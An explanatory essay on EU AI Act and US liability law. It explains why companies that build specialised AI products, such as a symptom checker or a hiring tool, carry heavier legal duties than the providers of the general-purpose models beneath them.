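# Why rules bind specialised AI products more tightly than the general-purpose models beneath them

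## What is the asymmetry, and which companies does it concern?

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on very large amounts of data that can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to explaining a blood test. Some companies put such a model into a general assistant that is open to almost any request, the best known being ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others build it into a specialised application, which they sell for one field or task, such as checking symptoms, screening job applicants or drafting contracts. The asymmetry is that in the European Union and the United States, the seller of the specialised application often takes on duties (tests, files, registration, sometimes a professional licence) that the company behind the model does not, even when the same model generates the answer in both products. It arises largely because regulators classify a product by its intended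 purpose, meaning the use its maker states in its instructions and marketing, and pay less attention to what else it can do.

Much of the vocabulary for describing the asymmetry comes from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Under the Act, a company's duties depend on which part of the work it did.

### How a model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean training data from across the internet. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with further examples and with feedback that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing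 a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which helps explain why most companies use somebody else's model.

The fourth stage is system integration, in which developers combine the model with the other components a usable product needs. Deployment to users comes next, followed by monitoring and updates. A different company can take over at the integration stage. It usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model on the provider's computers and receive the output. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download.

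The second company then writes standing instructions that go to the model with every request (a "system prompt") and designs the screen where people type and read. It may also connect a database from which the software fetches relevant passages, or fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples from one field.

Suppose a person has had a tight chest since breakfast and wants to know whether to see a doctor. They type the question into a typical symptom app. The app adds its maker's instructions to ask about age, breathlessness and arm pain, and to direct users with a likely heart attack to the emergency services. It also attaches passages from clinical guidelines, sends everything to a model through an API, filters the reply and displays it. The person could instead ask a general assistant that runs on the same model. The model would then receive the question with the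 model provider's all-purpose instructions and perhaps some web search results. The same model generates both answers, but two companies, the app's maker and the model provider, shape them.

### Model, system and the companies around them

In the AI Act's terms, each product is a system, and both are built on the same model. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

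The boundary between model and system is less clear than this example suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which define a model only by its place in a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that everything else belongs to the system. Under this definition, the symptom application's weights belong to the model, while its instructions, guideline database and interface belong to the system. A fine-tuning "adapter", a small set of extra trained weights that a company attaches to the original ones, counts as part of the model. Whether a filter does depends on whether its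 maker trained it.

The classification affects where the fault lies when an application fails. If the application tells someone with a heart attack to rest because its guideline database is out of date, the fault lies in the system. If the database contained the right passage but the model still gave bad advice, the fault lies at least partly in the model. Many real failures would be a mixture of the two. Sun and colleagues point to the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added had drawn out the material.

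The Act's names for the parties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, follow the same division. A provider is anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The model provider does this with the general-purpose model. A downstream provider, such as the maker of the symptom application, integrates a model into a system. The definition includes companies that integrate their own models, so the company behind a general assistant is strictly both a model provider and a downstream provider. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work, as a clinic would if it offered the symptom application to its patients. The person with the chest pain is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. All these parties, from the model provider to the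 person affected, form the value chain.

Fine-tuning seldom makes a company a model provider. Under guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A small firm that tunes such a model on medical conversations will use far less than that. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

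### What each company owes for the same answer

The table below lists the AI Act duties that are relevant to the chest-pain question once the whole Act applies. It rests on two assumptions that need argument. The first is that the symptom application is a type of medical device that outside assessors must check, which makes it "high-risk" under the Act. The second is that the general assistant is not high-risk.

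| | Maker of the symptom application | Model provider, for the model | Model provider, for its own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove | Conformity with the high-risk requirements, before sale | Nothing about medical advice; for the most capable models, evaluations aimed at "systemic risk" | Nothing about medical advice |
| Document | Risk management, data governance, human oversight, quality management, logs, instructions for use | Technical file for the authorities, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, public summary of training content | No technical file for the assistant as a product |
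| Register or notify | Entry in an official register | Notice to the Commission if the model crosses the systemic-risk threshold | Nothing |
| Tell the person | That an AI system is answering | Nothing | That an AI system is answering |

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the check on the high-risk requirements is part of the assessment that medical device law already demands, so the application's maker goes through a single procedure. The European Commission lists registration in an EU database among the general duties of high-risk providers. But the Act ties that database to a list of sensitive uses, and a product that is high-risk only because it is a medical device belongs in the register that device law provides.

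Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose it. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have some medical relevance because the definition includes harm to public health. But they concern harm on the scale of the Union, and nothing in the European Commission list requires a provider to measure how often its model mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

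Model providers have had to meet their duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties, the heaviest in the table, do not yet apply, and the maker of the symptom application answers mainly to medical device law.

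### Two asymmetries

The table shows two asymmetries, which public argument often confuses. The asymmetry along the chain is between the application's maker and the company that supplies its model. The maker must prove, document and register things about medical advice, and the supplier need not. The asymmetry between rival products concerns the application and the general assistant that the person with chest pain can open on the same phone. Both give advice about the same pain, but only the application's maker has to show that the advice is sound.

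Either can exist without the other. If the application's maker trained its own model, it would have no supplier but would still compete with assistants that answer the same question under lighter duties. If no company offered a general assistant, the maker would still depend on a supplier with few duties towards the patient.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the law is slow to hold suppliers of general-purpose models responsible. The developer of a task-specific system knows what it is for and often works on it with the customer, so both can foresee the likely harms. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its eventual uses, and legal liability usually requires foreseeability. Courts do not, for example, hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Wang and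 colleagues do not conclude that model providers should escape responsibility, because these companies are few, have great market power and keep control over the systems they release.

The telephone argument has some force for the supplier in the chest-pain example. That model provider did not write the application's instructions or choose its guidelines, and may not know that a given customer sells medical advice. The argument loses most of that force for the general assistant, because there the model provider writes the instructions, chooses the filters and receives the question about chest pain directly from the patient. The remaining justification for the lighter duties is that the company does not offer the assistant as a medical product. Whether that is a good enough reason is a separate question about intended purpose.

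Fixing one asymmetry can also leave the other in place. The amended Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. This helps the maker but does nothing for someone who puts a question to a general assistant. A law that put medical-device duties on general assistants would protect that person, but it would not settle who pays when a specialised application fails because of a flaw in the model its maker bought.

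One company can hold both positions at once. In the example, the model provider competes with the application's maker for the same patients while also selling it access to the model, on terms the provider sets. The two products also have different supervisors. The European Union amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive authority over most systems whose makers also built the underlying model. National authorities still supervise the application, which runs on another company's model.

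### Six marks of accountability

To ask whether the asymmetry moves risk towards companies that are harder to hold to account, one needs a meaning for "accountable" that an outsider can check. Six marks will serve:

1. A duty to test. The law obliges the company to test the product for the task in question before people rely on it. Tests that the company runs by choice are welcome but do not count, because it can stop running them.
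2. A licence or registration. An authority has approved the product or the professional behind it, or can at least find it in a register.
3. Records. The company must keep logs and files good enough for someone else to reconstruct what the product told the person with chest pain, and which version of the model was running at the time.
4. A regulator with power over the firm. Some named authority can demand the records, inspect the premises, impose fines and take the product off the market.
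5. Liability for harm. An injured person, or the family, can obtain compensation from the company in court.
6. Money to pay for it. The company has the assets or the insurance to meet the judgment.

The first three concern what a company does before anything goes wrong, and it can satisfy them all without any authority inspecting its files. The regulator's powers determine whether the paperwork has consequences. For the systems under its authority, the AI Office may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give access to its system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

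Liability is harder to determine from a statute. In American product liability law, as Wang and colleagues describe it, every company in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets the companies settle among themselves who pays. Component suppliers are partly exempt, but they are liable if the component is itself defective, if its integration makes it defective, or if they took a substantial part in the integration. That rule works for a bolt or a battery, which remains a separate thing inside the finished product, but it works badly for a model that another company has fine-tuned and wrapped in instructions, because a court cannot easily tell which company caused the bad advice. Wang and colleagues expect longer and costlier litigation. For the family in the chest-pain example, that cost would be an obstacle whatever a court eventually decided.

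Money needs its own entry because the company that scores better on the other entries may have less of it. The maker of the symptom application may be a start-up with a tested product, a registered device and complete logs, and still be unable to pay one large claim. Its model supplier, having spent hundreds of millions of dollars on development, is more likely to be able to pay, but it may have no duty to test for chest pain and a good defence as a supplier of components. A simple count of marks would put the start-up ahead, even though a family that won a judgment against it might not be paid.

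## Why do legal duties follow a product's stated purpose?

The company behind a general assistant avoids medical duties mainly because it does not offer the assistant as a medical product. Lawmakers could instead have based those duties on, for example, what a product does in use or what it can do. Each choice would place the duties on a different set of companies, even if their products gave the same answer about chest pain.

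### Purpose, function and capability

Under a purpose trigger, a product's legal duties depend on how its maker describes it. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as shown in the instructions, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation. The symptom application's maker invites people to check their symptoms, so it has medical duties. The company behind the general assistant describes it as a help with writing, study and everyday questions, so neither that company nor the model's supplier has medical duties. If the company began to advertise the assistant for checking chest pain, it would give the product a medical purpose, even if the code stayed the same. The definition may also cover software that is not sold. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), when a company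 builds a system for its own staff, that internal use is arguably its intended purpose.

A rule triggered by function would bind both the application's maker and the assistant's company, because both products tell a person whether to see a doctor. It probably wouldn't bind the model's supplier, since a model without an interface does nothing for a patient. But the assistant's function is hard to define, because it may check symptoms for three minutes and then plan a dinner. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) examines when an updated system still counts as the same system, and favours function as the basis for deciding. But it concludes that a statement of function is not enough to regulate these systems well, and recommends that providers test and document functions in relation to intended use.

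Duties based on capability would cover the most companies. They would bind the model's supplier, because every product built on the model draws on its ability to discuss chest pain. They would also bind a shoe shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on the same model and could discuss chest pain if somebody asked. To exclude the shop, lawmakers would need a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a law meant to discourage misuse of particular dangerous abilities could sort developers by how their models score on tests of those abilities. That works for abilities that few models have, but most current general-purpose models can discuss chest pain, so a threshold on that ability would exclude almost nobody.

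### Why older law favours makers of tools with many uses

American courts had to decide how far the maker of a versatile tool is responsible for its uses long before AI products existed. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). In 1976 Universal and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that owners used to copy the studios' programmes from television. The studios sought damages from Sony and an order against making and selling the machine, but nothing from the owners. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their recorders at least half the time for "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch later. The trial court ruled for Sony and compared the Betamax to a typewriter or a camera. An appeals court reversed that ruling, but the Supreme Court sided with Sony by five votes to four.

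Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for somebody else's infringement. The studios relied on a 1911 decision in which the Court held the producer of an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* liable when others exhibited it. Stevens distinguished that case because the producer had supplied the copied work itself and had advertised the showings. Courts had also held dance halls liable for the music of orchestras they hired, because the halls could control the performance. Sony, by contrast, had no contact with its customers after the sale. The studios' remaining argument was that Sony had reason to know some buyers would infringe, and Stevens found no copyright precedent for liability on that ground alone.

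Stevens therefore borrowed from patent law. A company that knowingly sells a component especially made for infringing a patent is liable as a contributory infringer, for helping someone else infringe. The Patent Act exempts a "staple article", an ordinary good with substantial noninfringing uses. Without the exemption, a patent holder could control the sale of goods the patent does not cover and keep them from people who wanted them for lawful purposes. Stevens applied the same rule to copying equipment, which need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting alone met that standard, because many other rights holders did not object to it and because it was fair use in the home even without permission. The Court therefore did not have to say how much lawful use would be enough.

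The Court has since narrowed this kind of liability further. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, decided in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 copyright notices in two years. A provider is now liable only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Sony's lack of contact with its buyers had helped it in the Betamax case, but Cox won even though it served its customers every day.

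These decisions concern wrongs that users commit with a tool. The person who asks about chest pain does nothing wrong, and the harm comes from the answer itself. If a Betamax had caught fire, its many lawful uses would have been no defence. The staple article doctrine therefore explains why courts hesitate to hold toolmakers liable for what their customers do, but it is a much weaker reason to excuse a company whose own product gives dangerous advice.

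### What a stated purpose makes possible

Product safety law applies before a product is sold, and it bases the maker's duties on how the maker describes the product. The AI Act took the idea of intended purpose from that body of law, as Luca Bertuzzi writes in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Under this approach, a narrow claim about a product binds its maker, while a maker who claims nothing in particular may give the regulator nothing to classify. *Sony* also protects makers whose products have a range of possible uses, so the maker of a general assistant benefits from both rules.

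The purpose test suited earlier AI well. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) describes how companies used to build one model for each problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan or detecting cancerous cells in an image. Governing the model was therefore practically the same as governing its use.

Wang and colleagues identify four differences between software with a stated purpose and general-purpose AI, and each helps explain why regulators still want a stated purpose. The first is the range of uses. The same model can rank job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and each use carries its own risks. A rule for the whole model has to leave out the details that make a particular use dangerous. It can cover only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so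 the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

A task-specific system is also easier to test. Its developer can hold back some records from training, run the finished system on them and compare its outputs with the known outcomes. Evaluators know what to measure and which inputs the system will receive, and others can repeat the test. For the symptom application, a tester could take several hundred past patients whose diagnoses are known and count the missed heart attacks. A general-purpose model has no specific task to be tested against, because its developer trained it to predict text. Evaluators mostly test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are a poor guide to how the model performs in a particular job. The model's behaviour also changes when another company fine-tunes it or rewrites its instructions.

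General-purpose models also raise legal problems that task-specific systems rarely raised. They can reproduce protected works, invent libellous claims, clone a voice for fraud or help someone design a weapon. Each problem belongs to a separate body of law with its own experts. A medical device authority can judge how many missed heart attacks are too many, but it has no particular expertise in copyright. When a product has a stated purpose, it is clear which authority is responsible for it.

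The remaining difference is the long value chain, which is one reason a model's developer cannot foresee many harms. The maker of a symptom app, by contrast, knows that people with chest pain will use it and can plan for them.

The argument from testing is strong against certifying a bare model, because the model's behaviour depends on what others build around it. The argument is weaker for a general assistant, because one company controls the whole product. A tester could test it on the same several hundred patients and count the same kinds of error. But nobody could do this for every use, so somebody has to choose which uses to test. The purpose test leaves much of that choice to the maker.

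Other triggers for legal duties have drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues describe how European rules on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. They obtained similar crops outside the rules, possibly with greater risks. When duties depend on a technical feature, companies have a reason to reach the same result without it.

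### How the AI Act gained a chapter on models

The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) calls a system's purpose one of the draft's foundations. General-purpose systems did not fit the draft because they had no particular purpose and people could use them for many.

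The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first responded by leaving general-purpose systems out. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), circulated that November, added an Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring any duties. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, would become the provider and carry the duties. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* objected that companies could avoid assessment for the systems that needed it most. But the contributor also saw an advantage, because a separate article let lawmakers write rules for general-purpose systems without burdening other low-risk AI.

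The governments then changed direction. In May 2022 the French presidency circulated a text that set requirements for general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. That December the governments adopted a position that would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). They left the details to secondary legislation, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

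OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, credits ChatGPT with spurring the debate on "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. The Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product. The talks broke down in November. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, France, Germany and other large countries asked to withdraw the model rules, partly out of concern for start-ups such as France's Mistral, and the Parliament's representatives walked out.

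The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a compromise dated 28 November, included an idea that would have reduced the difference in how rival specialised and general-purpose products are regulated. If deployers could use a general-purpose system directly in at least one high-risk scenario, its provider would have had to list the high-risk uses in the instructions and make the system comply with requirements set for it. The provider of an assistant that employers could use to rank job applicants would have had these duties because of what the assistant could do, whatever the provider had said about it.

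The final Act has no such duty. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) describes a lighter arrangement. Providers of general-purpose systems give information to companies that build high-risk products on them, and national authorities work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system usable for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules. The chapter on general-purpose models survived, although France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct in its place. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The negotiators also set the computing threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, where the governments had wanted 10^26 and the Parliament a figure below 10^25.

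The final Act has two triggers for legal duties. In the words of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), it regulates systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". A system's risk class still depends largely on its intended purpose. Neither trigger gives the general assistant duties about chest pain, because it has no declared medical purpose and capability brings only the systemic-risk duties.

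### When one product has no single purpose

How general a system looks depends on how finely its use is described. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) observes that a system looks very general if its use is "social media" and much less so if its use is "next-token prediction", which is how a language model guesses text step by step. The paper prefers to measure generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. A general assistant is clearly general on that measure, but a regulator cannot use it to tell which of those tasks the maker intended.

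Lawyers disagree about what counts as evidence of a company's intention. Bertuzzi reports that a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance distinguishes designing a system for a high-risk use from merely failing to prevent that use. On this reading, a company that does only the latter would have no legal duties for that use. Regulators might reply that a company that permits a high-risk use in its acceptable-use policy has accepted the use as part of the product. Some providers have already responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their licence terms.

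This kind of ban lets a company change its legal position by editing a document, whereas the seed producers had to breed their crops differently. If a general assistant's terms excluded medical use, the person with chest pain could still ask the question and might receive the same answer. The company could then cite the terms as evidence that it never intended a medical purpose. That evidence would be more convincing if the assistant also declined to answer.

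## What does the EU AI Act require of model providers and of firms that build on their models?

Most of the symptom application's duties come from medical device law, so it is a poor example of what the AI Act itself requires. Software that ranks job applicants is a better one, because no older product law covers it. Schnurr (2026) describes a typical case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). A firm licenses a general-purpose system from a large provider and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prewritten prompt, sends it through an API and returns a shortlist with a reason for each candidate. Suppose this firm, the toolmaker, has forty staff and sells the tool to employers such as a chain of shops.

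Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, so the tool is high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), the toolmaker becomes its provider by giving a general-purpose system that purpose, even if it changes nothing in the technology. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human decision, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is profiling as EU data protection law defines it, so the tool does not qualify.

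### The toolmaker's duties and the employer's

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the tool, and Article 17 requires the toolmaker to run a quality management system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the steps of risk management under Article 9. The toolmaker must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, mainly through design, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must repeat these steps for as long as the tool is in use. Before the first sale, it must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

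The Act leaves the choice of measure to the toolmaker. A toolmaker might take 1,000 past applications that experienced recruiters judged suitable, half from women and half from men, and count how many its tool shortlists. If the tool picks 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the rates are 60% and 48%. If the toolmaker had set a maximum gap of five percentage points, it would have to change the prompt, the scoring or the model, but with a maximum of fifteen it could go ahead, as long as it could defend that figure as appropriate for recruitment. European standards, which are late, should eventually make such choices less arbitrary.

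Article 10, on data, is awkward for a firm that did not train its model. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to be checked for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The toolmaker can examine the CVs it uses for testing, but not the enormous body of text on which its supplier trained the model. Article 10(6) limits these duties to testing data when a system's development involves no model training, but the wording leaves unclear whether the supplier's training counts. If it does, the toolmaker is also responsible for the supplier's training data.

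The tool also needs a technical file, automatic logs, instructions for employers, a design that lets a person oversee it, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The logs must be kept for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The July amendment lets every small and medium-sized company run a simpler quality management system, which the Act had previously allowed only for the very smallest companies.

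The tool must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. The maker of a recruiting tool does this check itself. Among Annex III systems, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric ones, such as face recognition, according to the European Union amendment. The toolmaker then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* sets out. After the sale it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Under the Act, these include breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a toolmaker that discovered unlawful discrimination in its rankings would have to report it. These duties make the toolmaker accountable on paper, but an employer can use the tool without any outsider having checked it.

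The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the employer, which is the deployer. The employer must follow the toolmaker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed is risky, it must stop using it and alert both the toolmaker and the national authority. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the tool's use; neither the toolmaker nor the model provider has to contact them.

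An employer can also take on the provider's duties. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for screening entry-level applicants and reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion. It feeds the system attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This would probably be a "substantial modification", which would make the retailer the provider of the altered system. Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, a human resources department that lowers the cut-off for the shortlist may affect who gets an interview without changing any code.

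### The model provider's duties and the dangers behind them

The computing power used to train a model helps determine whether its supplier has duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose even if its training exceeded that figure. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

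The European Commission's *Article 53* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep a technical file on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, which they hand over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks. They must also give a separate set of documents to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists further duties for providers of those models, who must evaluate them under standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level".

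None of this concerns the applicant whose CV the tool ranks last. According to the preamble to the July amendment, the high-risk requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Any of these could keep one person from getting a job. Systemic risk, by the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must always assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation) and look for others.

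A provider could reasonably argue that its systemic-risk assessment need not cover hiring discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention fundamental rights, and if thousands of employers used tools built on the same model, one bias could keep the same people out of work across Europe without any single employer noticing. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much smaller model can be just as biased against women or older applicants.

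The July amendment draws the same distinction between the companies. Its new Article 4a allows, under strict conditions, the processing of sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The toolmaker may use this permission for the bias checks that Article 10 requires. Model providers have the same permission, but for them the article "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

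Fine-tuning is unlikely to take the toolmaker over the one-third threshold and make it a model provider. Suppose the toolmaker trains the model further on 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or 10^8 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with a trillion parameters, one pass through the CVs takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. If the original model was trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is more than 5,000 times as many.

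Suppliers rarely publish exactly how much computation they used to train their models. If the toolmaker can neither find nor estimate that amount, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is more than fifty times the computation needed to fine-tune on the CVs. A firm that did exceed the threshold would have the model provider's duties only for its own modification. Fine-tuning has a more important effect on the toolmaker's duties under Article 10. Once it trains a model itself, it can no longer argue that the article covers only its testing data.

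### What the toolmaker can demand from its supplier

The toolmaker has to show that its tool ranks people accurately and fairly, but the supplier controls the component that does the ranking. Article 53 requires the supplier to give the toolmaker documents that provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the toolmaker to meet its own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include separate test results for men and women or for younger and older people. The supplier can meet the minimum with one set of documents for all its customers, whether they rank job applicants or write product descriptions. If the model is open-source and has no systemic risk, the supplier does not have to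 provide these documents.

Article 25, as amended (European Commission, *Article 25*), covers relationships between particular companies, though not all of it is relevant to hiring. Paragraph 3 makes the manufacturer of a regulated product, such as a lift, the provider of a high-risk system that serves as the product's safety component, and gives the maker of a hiring tool no claim on anyone. Paragraph 2 requires a system's original provider to cooperate with a company that turns that system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

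Article 25(4) is more useful because it requires the supplier to agree in writing on the help that the toolmaker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Oddly, a company that publishes its model's weights may therefore owe the toolmaker a written agreement but no documents under Article 53, even if their only contact was a download.

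It is uncertain how much the toolmaker could obtain in practice. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), also written for CERRE, finds that the paragraph specifies neither the information to be shared nor the form of access. Schnurr argues that a request should count only if the toolmaker needs the answer for a particular obligation, and that the right to ask should grow with the component's influence on the system's risks. The second proposal would favour the toolmaker, since the model largely determines the ranking. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. Microsoft sells access to models, so it has an interest in how such requests are limited, although CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

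Some of the most useful information is also the most sensitive. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could give the toolmaker its performance figures and testing procedures directly, under a non-disclosure agreement. The supplier could instead disclose more sensitive information, such as its data sources or known security weaknesses, to a regulator or trusted third party, which would check the information in confidence. He concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, because it requires the supplier to help the toolmaker itself. The toolmaker would also still have to defend its own conformity assessment, relying on someone else's assurance instead of the evidence.

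The toolmaker may have no contract with the model provider, because many firms use models through a cloud company that hosts several of them. Schnurr reads the paragraph as pointing towards a separate agreement with every supplier, which is unworkable when the toolmaker cannot identify them all. He prefers a chain in which the toolmaker asks the cloud company and the cloud company asks the model provider. But the paragraph mostly doesn't cover that last request, so the toolmaker would depend on a contract between the other two.

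A further proposal, from Schnurr, would weaken the toolmaker's position by letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2, and he accepts that a supplier within its scope cannot contract out of it. Under his proposal, however, a supplier that ruled out high-risk uses would fall outside that scope, unless it had marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Schnurr worries that suppliers might otherwise withdraw from high-risk fields altogether, or find that duties meant for a few products had spread to all their customers. The concern is fair, but some providers already use this kind of contractual ban, and a toolmaker that built on such a model anyway would be in breach of its contract and have no right to help.

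A supplier that does not opt out can still offer only its standard terms. Article 25 sets no deadline or price for the agreement and no procedure for resolving disputes. A firm of forty people has little bargaining power against a company with millions of customers. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use is voluntary.

Model updates create a different problem, because the toolmaker's test results apply only to the version it tested. Schnurr's paper on evolving systems considers a case in which a toolmaker replaces the general-purpose model under a recruiting tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. This may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on whether the original conformity assessment anticipated the change. If it is a substantial modification, the toolmaker has to repeat the assessment, and the timing may depend on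 when the model supplier retires the old version.

### Dates, fines and a temporary reversal

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and reflect the postponement in the July amendment.

| | Model provider | Toolmaker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Supervisor | The Commission's AI Office, with power to fine since 2 August 2026 | National authority | National authority |
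| Highest fine for breaching them | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same, but whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized firm | The same as the toolmaker |

The rules for fines are similar, but the amounts differ greatly. A toolmaker with annual sales of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while a model provider with annual sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

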